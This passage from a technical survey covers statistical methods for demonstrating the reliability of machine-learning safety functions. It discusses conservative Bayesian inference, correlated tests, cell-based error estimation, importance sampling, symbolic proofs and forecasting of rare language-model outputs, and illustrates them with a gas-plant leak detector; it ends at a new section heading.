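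With α = β = 1, the prior is uniform, like the one Littlewood and Wright used. After 649 leaks without a miss, the probability that the PFD is at most 0.0046 is 1 − 0.9954⁶⁵⁰, or 95%, so the uniform prior saves only one test.

A more informative prior can save many tests, but the saving may depend on a part of the prior that nobody can check. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use three beta priors that all have a mean PFD of 0.0001:

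| α and β | Prior probability that PFD ≤ 0.0001 | Prior probability that PFD ≤ 0.000001 | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence in 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 20,000 | 59% | 0.02% | 27,400 |
| 1 and 10,000 | 63% | 1% | 20,000 |
| 0.1 and 1,000 | 83% | 53% | 4,800 |

The last prior needs less than a fifth as many tests as the first because it puts more than half of its probability on PFDs below one in a million. Checking directly whether a PFD is that low would take about three million failure-free demands. So in practice nobody can say which shape is right, and an assessor who picks one for convenience may be assuming most of the conclusion.

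### The worst prior that fits a stated confidence

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires much less from the assessor. In the simplest form, the assessor states only a confidence a that the PFD is at most e, usually the developers' design goal. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. CBI finds the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim that the PFD is at most some larger value b.

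A system with a PFD of p passes n independent demands with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. This determines the worst prior after n successes:

- The share a lies somewhere between 0 and e. The successes support it least if all of it is at e.
- The remaining share, 1 − a, lies above e. Anything between e and b would support the claim, so the worst prior puts nothing there.
- Above b, a system is most likely to pass all n demands if its PFD is only just above b, so the whole of 1 − a goes there.

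By Bayes' theorem, the confidence in b is then

a(1 − e)ⁿ / [a(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, prove that no prior consistent with the assessor's statement gives a lower value. To reach 95%, the number of successes must be at least

n = ln[19(1 − a)/a] / ln[(1 − e)/(1 − b)].

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the PFD is at most 0.0001, and the claim is 0.001. Then n = ln 2.11 / 0.00090, or 830 successes, compared with 2,995 without a prior. The saving depends heavily on a:

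| Prior confidence that PFD ≤ 0.0001 | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence in 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,710 |
| 0.5 | 3,270 |
| 0.7 | 2,329 |
| 0.8 | 1,731 |
| 0.9 | 830 |
| 0.95 | 0 |

If a is below about 0.56, CBI requires more tests than the ordinary bound, because the worst-case prior places all the remaining probability just above the claimed limit.

For the leak detector, 90% confidence in a PFD of 0.001 would reduce the test from 650 leaks to 207. However, no number of successes could then support a claim stricter than 0.001, since the assessor has given no reason to believe the PFD is lower. Claims only slightly above the design goal also require much more testing. In the earlier example, changing the goal from 0.0001 to 0.0009 would increase the requirement from 830 demands to about 7,470.

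### What could justify 90% confidence in a trained model

The 830 successes raise the confidence only from 90% to 95%, so most of it comes from the prior. If the earlier evidence justified no more than 70% confidence, the same successes would raise it only to 83%.

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no dangerous faults after long operation. The assessor would lower that fraction somewhat out of prudence, and could raise it again after failure-free simulation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, also consider independent tests, robustness analyses and the quality of the development work. They regard *a* as an expert judgement that has no single correct value and should be elicited by a formal procedure, like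 the one in the American nuclear risk study NUREG-1150. Such a procedure makes the judgement easier to examine, but it doesn't give the experts any new evidence. If several values are defensible, Salako and Muhammad advise trying all of them.

For a trained model, much of this evidence is weak. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 90% of comparable models meet their goals would take 29 such models, all of them successful. Establishing that even one of them had a PFD of at most 0.0001 would take about 30,000 failure-free demands. Comparable models are also hard to identify, since two networks of the same design can have different blind spots if their training data differ. Salako and Zhao mention development to SIL 3 as partial grounds for 90% confidence in a PFD of 0.001, but that argument applies poorly to a model whose specification is a data set.

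Earlier tests of the model do not solve the problem, because justifying 90% confidence in a failure probability below 0.0001 by testing alone would take about 23,000 failure-free demands. That is nearly eight times as many as it takes to establish the claim of 0.001 with no prior. Engineers also must not count the same demands in both the prior and n.

The prior therefore has to rest mainly on something other than testing. The most promising basis that Zhao and colleagues offer is the simple backup system that can stop a car. If the backup uses no machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods. That verification could justify strong confidence in the car as a whole, but not in its trained model. The gas plant has no obvious equivalent, because a backup would have to find the leaks itself. It seems hard at present to defend 90% confidence that the leak detector alone meets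 a goal several times stricter than the claim.

### Road tests of self-driving cars

Zhao and colleagues used CBI to revisit Kalra and Paddock's question of how many miles self-driving cars must drive without a death to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. The design goal is a rate 100 times lower than the human rate. With 90% prior confidence that the cars meet this goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With only 10% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million.

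A manufacturer might try to justify the prior by pointing to a falling rate of disengagements (occasions when a human driver takes over). Zhao and colleagues fitted statistical growth models to 528 disengagements Waymo reported over 51 months. After they corrected the models for past bias, the best estimate was about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for safety claims. The latest software update may have broken the trend, and the models would not reflect that until the next failure. A better car may also make its driver less attentive, and disengagements would then fall partly because the driver misses dangerous situations.

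### What a single failure costs

After a failure, the worst prior changes. A nearly perfect system would be very unlikely to have failed, so the observed failure counts most strongly against the share a if that share lies at the lowest PFD the assessor considers possible. CBI therefore needs a floor, a value below which the assessor is certain that the PFD does not lie. In the example with a = 0.9, a goal of 0.0001 and a claim of 0.001, the number of demands needed for 95% confidence when exactly one fails is:

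| Lowest PFD considered possible | Total demands, one of them a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 5,400 |
| 0.000001 | 7,660 |
| 0.000000001 | 14,560 |
| 0 | no number is enough |

The ordinary confidence bound requires about 4,740 tests. So CBI is more lenient than the ordinary bound until the system fails, and stricter after the first failure. Oddly, an assessor who admits that the system cannot be nearly perfect needs fewer tests. That admission is at least easy to defend for trained models. Salako and Muhammad cite a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six data sets, in which errors persisted.

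The floor can largely determine the result. Zhao and colleagues suppose that self-driving cars have caused 43 deaths, and ask how many miles would support a claim that their death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. A uniform prior requires 6.4 billion miles, while CBI with a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile requires 78.9 billion. But 43 deaths in 78.9 billion miles is a rate 16 times lower than the claimed one. CBI requires the extra miles mainly because, under its worst-case prior, a good car would almost never have killed anyone.

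Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, obtained similar results for predictions. With a uniform prior, meeting Littlewood and Wright's target for the next 46 demands takes 4,602 failure-free demands. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to PFDs below 0.000001, between 0.000001 and 0.0001, and above 0.0001. The worst prior with the same three probabilities requires 46,861 failure-free demands, about ten times as many. The exact shape of the uniform prior, which looks neutral, therefore reduces the number of tests required by about 42,000. If one demand fails, the totals are 9,229 with the uniform prior and 52,320 with the worst prior.

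Confidence cannot recover after a failure if the assessor states only how much prior probability lies below and above a single PFD value. The worst-case prior then puts the lower share at a PFD of exactly 0, which the failure rules out, and the upper share at a PFD close to 1. The predicted probability of future success is therefore zero, however many successes follow. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the system is very reliable and also that it is not perfect.

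### Failures of unknown type

An assessor may know that a system failed but not how. Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine this problem for a self-driving car's monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. It can be difficult to tell which of these happened. If the car brakes and nothing follows, someone has to simulate what would have happened without the braking.

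In their example the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor's total failure probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. As long as no failure occurs, the number of tests needed is the same whether or not the records would distinguish the two types. After one failure the requirements diverge. For a monitor that had completed about 9 × 10¹¹ classifications before failing, the number of further successes needed to restore 95% confidence is:

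- about 10¹⁰ if the assessor does not know the type of the failure
- about 10¹³ if the assessor knows the type and is certain that each type has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵
- infinite if the assessor knows the type but has a floor only for the total failure probability.

The infinite case arises because a floor on the total still allows a good monitor that makes only one type of error. If the observed failure is of the other type, a sceptical assessor can suppose that no good monitor would have produced it and conclude that this one is bad. An assessor who does not know the type cannot reason this way, so less complete records lead to a more optimistic conclusion. When types are missing, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest result.

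The gap is much smaller at modest targets. Consider the earlier claim of 0.001 with a goal of 0.0001, and two types of failure, each with a floor of 0.000001. The claim then requires about 7,000 demands in total if there is one failure of unknown type, and about 8,500 if its type is known. The result also depends on how finely the assessor classifies failures. Missed leaks could be divided by weather, background or size, and each further division makes it easier to suppose that a good detector would never fail in that way. The assessor therefore needs to justify each such division, as well as the floors.

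### Why confidence can fall as successes accumulate

The formulas so far assume that demands are independent. Salako and Zhao relax this assumption with a model that has two parameters, the PFD and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. If λ equals the PFD, the demands are independent, and if λ is larger, failures cluster. When λ = 1, every demand has the same outcome as the first. A system with a PFD of 0.001 would then pass a million demands in a row with probability 0.999, so passing them would give almost no information about the PFD.

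Suppose the assessor in the earlier example, with a = 0.9, also thinks there is a 1% chance that outcomes cluster. The worst prior assigns this 1% to a system with a PFD just above 0.001 that always repeats its first result. The confidence in the claim becomes

0.9(1 − e)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − e)ⁿ + 0.09(1 − b)ⁿ + 0.01(1 − b)],

with e = 0.0001 and b = 0.001. The last term does not shrink as n grows, while the others do.

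| Successes without a failure | Confidence if demands are certainly independent | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 4,400 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 20,000 | nearly 100% | 92% |
| 50,000 | nearly 100% | 38% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 0.4% |

The decline is reasonable, though counterintuitive. A system with a PFD of 0.0001 would fail an average of five times in 50,000 independent demands, so a run of 50,000 successes would be surprising even for a system that meets its design goal. It would not be surprising if all the demands were easy or if the equipment that records failures was broken. As the run gets longer, those explanations become more plausible than the possibility that the system is good.

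Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall with the three beta priors, so the effect does not depend on a prior concentrated at two points. They also prove that any doubt about positive correlation eventually drives the worst-case confidence to zero. Doubt about negative correlation, where failures and successes tend to alternate, made no noticeable difference in their failure-free examples.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that a small doubt about whether demands are independent can greatly raise the bound on the PFD. After 100,000 successful demands with a design goal of 0.00001, the 99% bound is 0.000047 if the demands are independent, but 0.1 if there is a 0.35% doubt that they are.

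The decline does not occur if the software might be completely free of faults, because fault-free software would never fail. If the 90% in the example were confidence in a PFD of exactly zero, the worst-case confidence in the claim would rise to 98.9% and stay there. Salako and Zhao think this exception may apply to simple reactor protection software but not to self-driving cars, which depend on imperfect learned components. It seems unlikely to apply to the leak detector either.

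A few failures can help build confidence in a system. One failure among many successes rules out the most damaging explanation, that the system always repeats its first result. Confidence can then approach 100%, although this may take very many more successes. But if the failures are isolated and the assessor's belief in clustering is at least as strong as the belief that the system meets its design goal, the worst-case confidence stays at zero regardless of later results.

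After a long run of successes, engineers can look for problems in the testing that could have produced it. At the gas plant, they could vary the weather and background of the staged leaks and confirm that their records would show a miss. These checks would give them reason to reduce the doubt, but more successes of the same kind would not.

### One failure rate for different conditions

In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) objects to describing a car by a single failure rate. Such a "black-box" model treats every mile alike, although a car may be much more dangerous on some roads than on others. In a contrived example, Popov divides driving into five conditions and gives each a prior for the accident probability per mile. Another prior covers the share of miles driven in each condition. The most dangerous condition has an expected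 accident probability of 0.0066 per mile and initially an expected 10% share of the miles.

Five cars then drive 500 miles without an accident, 127 of those miles in the worst condition. Popov's model lowers the expected accident probability in every condition, to about 0.0047 in the worst one. But the worst condition is more common in the test miles than expected, so the model also raises its estimated share to 23%. This second change has the larger effect, so the expected accident probability over all miles rises from about 0.0023 to 0.0025 despite the accident-free test.

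This result depends mostly on treating the test miles as a sample of future driving. If the shares stay at their original values, the same 500 miles lower the expected accident probability to about 0.0020. A company that deliberately sent its cars onto difficult roads would learn little about how often its customers will drive there. Popov's example therefore shows that a pooled count of miles is misleading when the mix of conditions in the test differs from what the assessor assumed, not that accident-free driving is evidence against safety.

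Popov also compares the posterior confidence from CBI with that from the five-condition model:

| | Accident probability at most 0.002 | Accident probability at most 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior confidence | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| CBI as Popov calculates it | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| CBI with the prior share placed at the claimed value | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Five-condition model | 0.36 | 0.76 |

Popov's figures for CBI appear to be too high. They match the formula only if the 41% and 82% shares are placed at an accident probability of 0.001, but Popov's prior gives only 2.8% confidence in a value that low. Placing the shares at the claimed values, as the worst case requires, leaves the confidence unchanged from the prior. That confidence is still higher than in the five-condition model, so the criticism still holds, although the difference between the two models is smaller.

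With two accidents in the 500 miles, CBI instead gives the lower confidence. Popov's CBI calculation gives a confidence of 0.00003 that the accident probability is at most 0.002, compared with 0.34 from the five-condition model. Popov concludes that CBI can be too optimistic when there are no accidents and extremely pessimistic after very few, and doubts that it is useful in practice.

The five-condition model treats the accident probabilities in different conditions as independent, an assumption Popov acknowledges is questionable. Under it, an assessor learns nothing about snow from a thousand accident-free miles in rain. A black-box model in effect assumes the opposite, that every mile is equally informative about all conditions. Miles in one condition probably provide some, but not equal, evidence about the others, since one fault can cause accidents in several conditions.

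Salako and Muhammad replied in their 2026 paper that CBI guarantees the lowest confidence only among priors that use the same statistical model and the same evidence. Popov's model uses additional evidence, the number of miles in each condition, so it can give lower confidence without contradicting the guarantee. They add that CBI would have been conservative in Popov's example too if it had accounted for the conditions. They are correct, but they in effect concede that CBI can be too optimistic when it leaves the conditions out. If the gas plant's engineers know that their staged leaks included less fog than future leaks will, they therefore have to include that in the model, even if they use the most pessimistic prior for a single PFD.

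## Estimating rare failures by dividing up the inputs

The tests described so far count every leak equally, although engineers usually know that a detector is more likely to fail in fog than in clear daylight. Other methods divide the possible inputs into regions, estimate how often inputs will fall in each region and how often the detector fails there, and add up the products. The PFD of 0.0089 calculated earlier was a sum of this kind, with daylight, night and fog as the regions. With much smaller regions, a computer can generate most of the tests, so a crew could have fewer leaks to stage.

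### Cells, weights and errors

Dong and colleagues developed a model of this type and used it to estimate how often their underwater vehicle's classifier is wrong. It divides the input space into m small cells and computes

p = Σ qᵢ eᵢ, summed over i = 1 to m,

where qᵢ is the probability that the operational profile gives to cell i, and eᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong.

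The first step is to choose the size of the cells. All inputs in a cell should have the same correct label, because otherwise nobody could tell which answers are errors. Dong and colleagues find the shortest distance between two recorded examples with different labels and make the cells slightly smaller than that. They rely on earlier research on real image sets, which found that images of different things differ by much more than the small changes researchers use to test robustness.

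The second step estimates the weights qᵢ by kernel density estimation, which puts a smooth hump over each recorded input and adds up the humps. In one dimension, with recorded inputs X₁ to Xₙ, the density at x is

f(x) = (1/nh) Σ K((x − Xⱼ)/h), summed over j = 1 to n,

where K is the shape of the hump, often a normal curve, and the bandwidth h is its width. A cell's weight is the density at its centre times the cell's size. Suppose five past leaks happened 10, 12, 13, 20 and 40 metres from the camera. With a bandwidth of 5 metres, a cell one metre wide has a weight of 0.047 at 15 metres and 0.0044 at 30 metres, although no leak happened at either distance. With a bandwidth of 2 metres, the weight at 30 metres drops to 0.0000003, about 15,000 times less. The bandwidth can therefore determine the weight of exactly those rare inputs that matter most for safety.

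The third step estimates the error eᵢ. A program draws random inputs from the cell, runs the classifier on them and counts the wrong answers. To do this it needs the cell's correct label:

- If the cell contains recorded examples with one label, that label applies to the whole cell.
- If it contains examples with different labels, the model sets the error to 1, the worst case.
- If it contains no examples, the program takes whichever label the classifier itself gives most often in that cell.

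The saving comes from the first rule, because one labelled image supplies the correct answer for any number of slightly altered copies.

Finally, the model adds up the products. Since both factors are only estimates, it also adds up their variances,

V = Σ [eᵢ² Var(qᵢ) + qᵢ² Var(eᵢ) + Var(qᵢ) Var(eᵢ)],

and reports the estimate plus 1.96√V as an upper bound with 97.5% confidence.

### A trial with points in a square

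Braband and Schäbe ended their analysis with a challenge about points in a plane that belong to two classes. Dong and colleagues tried their model on a task of this kind from Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier has to label points in a square with sides of length 1. The closest recorded points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so they used cells with sides of 0.004, which makes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. At 0.04 seconds per cell, the calculation takes about 42 minutes. They also used two data sets of their own, one sparse and one dense:

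| Data set | Test error | Cell error, all cells weighted equally | Estimate with profile weights | Stated upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens task | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 | 0.004899 |
| Sparse | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 | 0.008319 |
| Dense | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 | 0.005252 |

In the Siemens task, the classifier makes most of its errors near the middle of the square, where the two classes meet. Points are also most common there, so the profile weights raise the estimate from 0.0030 to 0.0049.

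The stated bound of 0.004899 for the Siemens task does not match the formula. The paper lists a variance of 0.000004, which gives a standard deviation of 0.002 and a bound of about 0.0088. The formula gives the stated bound only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation, and the same is true of the other two rows. The same figures appear in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which contains the first version of the model, and in the October 2022 manuscript of the journal article by Dong and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that the column is mislabelled.

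Even if the column is only mislabelled, the bound is implausibly close to the estimate. The formula for V assumes that the estimates for different cells are independent, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify. They used a bandwidth of 0.2, fifty times the side of a cell, so a single recorded point raises the weights of thousands of neighbouring cells at once. If all 62,500 cells contributed equally and their errors were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation would be √62,500 = 250 times as large, and the bound would be about 0.0069.

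The difference between the estimate and the test error is more worrying. If the test points follow the operational profile, as the cell model assumes its data do, the test error is a direct estimate of the same p. Yet the cell model's estimate is 3.7 times lower for the Siemens task and nearly ten times lower for the sparse data. Chance is unlikely to explain this unless the test sets were very small. With 500 test points, an error of 0.0180 would mean nine mistakes, and a classifier with a true p of 0.0049 would make nine or more in only about one in a thousand such tests. Dong and colleagues take the low cell errors as a sign that the classifier is robust, meaning that small disturbances seldom change its answers, but a robust classifier can still be consistently wrong.

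### Cells without data

The rule for empty cells can hide this kind of error. If the classifier is wrong on 30% of the inputs in an empty cell, the vote picks the correct label and the model records an error of 30%, but if the classifier is wrong on all of them, the vote picks the wrong label and the model records an error of zero. The vote always selects the label with the fewest disagreements, so apart from sampling noise, the recorded error never exceeds the true error. The difference from the test error was largest for the sparse data and smallest for the dense data, which fits this explanation, though three data sets are too few to prove it.

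In the mountain plant described earlier, the detector misses every plume against snow, and these plumes make up 1.8% of leaks. If the records contain no leak against snow, those cells are empty, and the detector's vote in them is "no leak". The model would then give a failure probability of 0.002, from the plumes against low sun, instead of the true 0.020. The detector would appear to meet its budget of 0.0046, when its true failure probability is more than four times that.

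Dong and colleagues explicitly assume that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. They call this a strong assumption if there are regions where the classifier fails badly, and suggest that people could label such regions. But systematic failures occur in such regions, and engineers usually don't know where they are.

A safer rule is to count every unexamined cell as a failure. Zhao and colleagues mention this option for inputs with too many cells to examine. The tester ranks the cells by weight, tests those that make up, say, 99% of the profile, and sets the error in the rest to 1. This can add as much as 0.01 to the estimate, more than twice the leak detector's budget. To stay within that budget, the tested cells would have to cover more than 99.54% of the profile, and they would need labels that do not come from the detector's own votes.

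Engineers can use the Good–Turing estimate to roughly estimate the probability that a new input falls in a cell they have never seen. The estimate is the share of recorded inputs that are alone in their cell. With photographs, almost every image is alone in its cell, so the estimate is close to one, and engineers following the safe rule could claim almost nothing about reliability.

### From points to pictures

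The space of real images has far too many cells to examine, so Dong and colleagues estimate the profile in a compressed space. They train a variational autoencoder, in which one network reduces an image to a short code of numbers and another rebuilds an image from the code. The codes have 8 numbers for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 16 for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They fit the density to these codes, rebuild each image, and surround it with a small region of disturbed copies. They then measure the classifier's error in a random sample of these regions and take the weighted average.

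On both data sets, the average error in these regions was higher than the ordinary test error, whereas in the square it was lower. For MNIST, the estimate weighted by the profile was far below the unweighted one, with a loose upper bound. For CIFAR10, the two estimates were close. In the first version by Zhao and colleagues, which tested only the cells with the highest weights, the estimate was 0.037 for MNIST, compared with a test error of 0.024, and 0.234 for CIFAR10, compared with 0.085.

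Whether the higher figures are more realistic depends on the disturbances. The model assumes that all disturbed copies in a region are equally likely, which fits random sensor noise better than fog or shadow. This assumption matters when engineers compare detectors. Dong and colleagues also trained a CIFAR10 classifier on deliberately disturbed images. Its error on normal test photographs was 0.163, nearly twice the ordinary classifier's 0.085, yet its estimated reliability was higher. In a trial with a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, the same kind of training reduced average precision from 0.98 to 0.81 and may have made the classifier less reliable, according to the model's estimate.

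The weighting also appears to count common images twice. If the recorded images follow the profile, common kinds of image already appear more often in a random sample of them, and multiplying by the density favours them again. Suppose that two kinds of leak fill regions of equal size in the compressed space and make up 90% and 10% of leaks, and that the detector misses 0.1% of the first kind and 5% of the second. The true failure probability is 0.0009 + 0.0050 = 0.0059, which a plain average over the recorded images would estimate correctly. Double weighting changes the ratio of the two kinds from 9:1 to 81:1 and gives 0.0016.

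The method for pictures examines only the surroundings of recorded images, so it does not need the classifier's votes and gives no weight to kinds of image missing from the records. The rebuilt underwater images also kept the objects but blurred the background, which may determine whether a leak detector sees the plume.

### Where the profile comes from

Training images are a poor guide to the profile. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) points out that developers normally collect balanced data so that a model learns every category well, especially when they do not yet know how people will use it. Developers can also estimate the profile from the history of similar products, expert judgement, simulation and, once the system is in use, the inputs it receives. Inputs used to estimate the profile do not need labels, so they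 are much cheaper than test data.

Data on leaks in fog can still be scarce. The gas plant expects one leak in ten years, so its engineers would need to combine weather records with leaks at other sites. Suppose they find 100 comparable leaks, five of them in fog. The 95% confidence interval for the share of leaks in fog then runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. If the safety function fails on 10% of leaks in fog, as in the earlier example, fog contributes between 0.0016 and 0.0113 to the PFD. At the upper end, fog alone would push the PFD above the target of 0.01, and further tests of the detector would not narrow this range.

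Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes building the profile from conditions that people can name. An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. Wiesbrock describes it as a tree of objects and properties, divides each property into classes, and specifies how common each class is. Because properties depend on one another, full tables of conditional probabilities for a whole railway would be unmanageable. If temperature has five classes and depends on four seasons and six times of day, its table alone has 120 entries. Wiesbrock therefore has the modeller write each dependence as a simple rule, such as "the faster the type of line, the straighter the track", and set how strictly it holds. An algorithm then calculates a joint distribution that follows the rule as closely as possible and keeps the specified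 share of every class.

Wiesbrock's main example is a driverless train. A track has three to seven sections, each with a length, curvature and direction that depend on the type of line. The model also includes weather, signals, road crossings, stations and cars, and a program samples scenes from it. Many of the probabilities are placeholders, such as uniform distributions, so the example shows how to build a profile but does not provide one for a real railway.

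The classes should be fine enough that the detector's failure rate is about the same throughout each class. Classes serve the same purpose as the cells but are easier to test, because a crew can stage a leak "at night, in fog, at 30 metres" but could hardly stage one that falls in a particular cell of a compressed image space. Engineers can also reweight old test results to match the conditions expected in use. If 0.5% of test leaks were in fog but 5% of real leaks will be, each result in fog counts ten times. The estimate then depends largely on the few results in fog, which makes it less precise.

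A good profile makes the test representative but does not by itself make it shorter. Wiesbrock gives a formula for the number of tests needed to distinguish a detector with half the permitted failure rate from one exactly at the limit. For the leak detector, whose permitted failure rate is 0.0046, the formula gives about 5,600 leaks for a 90% chance of accepting the better detector and a 5% chance of accepting the other. Wiesbrock therefore recommends combining the method with simulation.

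### Testing more where failures are likely

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by drawing more inputs from the regions where failures are likely, then correcting for the oversampling. If a region has probability Q in the profile and probability R in the test, each failure there counts as Q/R failures.

Suppose 0.3% of leaks at a plant happen against snow, and the detector misses 40% of those and no others, so p is 0.0012. In 1,000 ordinary test leaks, about three would be against snow. The engineers would expect 1.2 misses, and the standard error of their estimate would be 0.0011, nearly as large as p. If they stage 500 of the 1,000 leaks against snow, each miss there counts as 0.003/0.5 = 0.006 of a miss. They expect 200 misses, which again gives an estimate of 200 × 0.006/1,000 = 0.0012, but the standard error falls to 0.00007. Ordinary testing would need about 280,000 leaks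 for the same precision.

However, this precision depends on the detector having no other weakness. The detector caught all 500 of the remaining leaks, but this only shows at 95% confidence that its miss rate on other backgrounds is below 0.006, a limit larger than the whole budget. Importance sampling is therefore much less useful for ruling out unknown weaknesses than for measuring a known one.

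Without the correction, the number of failures found is weak evidence of how often users will encounter one. Zhao and colleagues cite conventional software in which about a third of the faults would take 5,000 years of normal use to appear.

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. To estimate how often random disturbance makes the detector miss a given plume, a program creates 1,000 disturbed images and ranks them by the detector's confidence that there is a leak. It keeps the 100 with the lowest confidence, makes new variants that stay below the highest confidence among those 100, and repeats the process until the detector misses the plume. If each step has a probability of 0.1 and a miss takes six steps, the probability of a miss is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This takes 6,000 images and, in the ideal case, gives a standard error of about 23% of the result.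 Ordinary sampling would need about 18 million images for the same precision. Dong and colleagues used this technique to measure the error around each picture.

Splitting needs a score that changes gradually as inputs get closer to causing a failure. If the detector misses white plumes against snow with high confidence, small changes to images of other plumes may never produce such a case, and the estimated failure probability would be tiny only because the search missed these failures.

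It also requires images that engineers can vary at will, so they use it with artificial disturbances or in a simulator. More runs then reduce the sampling error but not the difference between simulation and reality. In the splitting example, if each of the six steps were 20% less likely in the simulator than in reality, the estimate would be 0.8⁶ = 0.26 times the true value. In the importance-sampling example, if 0.6% of leaks happened against snow instead of the assumed 0.3%, the true failure probability would be twice the estimate.

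Dong and colleagues accept evidence from simulation if developers can justify its realism, cover enough scenarios and run at least some tests in the real world. These real-world tests cannot confirm a probability of one in a million, but they can check the early steps. If a tenth of simulated images fall below the first confidence level, about a tenth of comparable real images should too.

### Proving part of the input space safe

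After importance sampling, doubt remained about the backgrounds that the engineers had tested only lightly. Proof can remove that kind of doubt for part of the input space. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) combine random tests with symbolic analysis, which is mathematical reasoning about a program's branches.

The paper's example is a safety monitor that returns "safe" for any input below 50 and can fail only at 50 or above. Under the assumed profile, 99.43% of inputs are below 50. One call to an automatic solver proves that the monitor cannot fail on any of them. The program then draws all its tests from the remaining 0.57%, where each test is about 175 times as informative as one drawn from the whole profile.

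If the inputs that the proof does not cover have a total weight W, about 3W/t failure-free tests on them are enough for 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most t. For a limit of 10⁻⁹, a proof that covers 99.9% of inputs reduces the number of tests from three billion to three million. For the leak detector, a proof that covered 90% of leaks would reduce the test from 650 leaks to about 65.

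Ray and Thakkar's method, DiSE, repeatedly chooses between another proof and more tests, depending on which is expected to gain more for the effort. Inputs that it has neither proved safe nor tested count in full towards the uncertainty, as in the safe rule for unexamined cells. The resulting interval remains valid whenever engineers stop, so they can watch the results as they come in, which the fixed test plans described earlier do not allow.

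In one experiment with a rare event, DiSE reached a decision after about 520 runs, while ordinary sampling had not reached one after 200,000 when the rate was close to the limit. The advantage was smaller on 126 programs from a software verification competition. DiSE calculated the exact rate for 59 of them, compared with 51 for symbolic analysis alone, but ordinary sampling did better on 62, and its typical interval was narrower.

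These were ordinary programs with whole-number inputs, and Ray and Thakkar assume that the profile is known exactly. Proofs about large image networks are much harder and, as the National Academies noted, cover only narrow kinds of disturbance. Dong and colleagues suggest using such proofs inside individual cells, but each proof normally covers a region smaller than a cell. For the gas plant, the method seems better suited to the conventional code that turns the detector's outputs into a command to the valve.

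### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

Language models have a similar problem on a larger scale, because a model may be tested on thousands of queries before release and then receive billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates the risk at that scale by extrapolating from a small test. A language model usually draws its answer at random, so each query has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. Developers can often measure this probability even when it is far too small to detect by sampling answers, because the model assigns a probability to every possible text.

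Jones and colleagues convert each query's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). In the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly with the score, as extreme value theory predicts for many distributions. To make the forecast, they fit a line to the highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

Suppose one test query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁹ of producing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. On the straight line, the exponent shrinks by a third each time the queries become ten times rarer. One query in 10,000 would have a probability of at least 10⁻⁴, one in 100,000 about 0.002, and one in a million about 0.017. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly produce no harmful answer, but many millions of queries would probably produce some.

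Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict when harmful behaviour would appear over up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Because they checked their predictions against larger samples, they have stronger support for the straight line than Braband and Schäbe or Levy and Perl have for their assumed normal distributions. The straight line is still an assumption beyond the range that anyone has checked. The forecast also requires future queries to resemble the test queries, and they won't if users learn which questions produce the harmful answer.

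The leak detector is deterministic, so engineers would have to extrapolate from its confidence scores instead. Those scores would not reveal a plume that the detector misses with high confidence.

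## Redundant channels whose failures are not independent

One detector may easily detect a plume that another misses with high confidence. If either of two channels can close the valve, a leak goes unprotected only when both miss it, so a pair might meet a limit that nobody could demonstrate for a single detector. Multiplying the two PFDs gives the pair's PFD only if the detectors fail independently. Under that assumption, two detectors with a PFD of 0.0046 each would together have a PFD of 0.0046² ≈ 0.000021, and the engineers would not need the about 142,000 failure-free leaks it takes to test that figure directly.

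The product is correct only if the detectors fail independently, and a faint plume in fog is hard for almost any detector.

### Why separately built channels fail together

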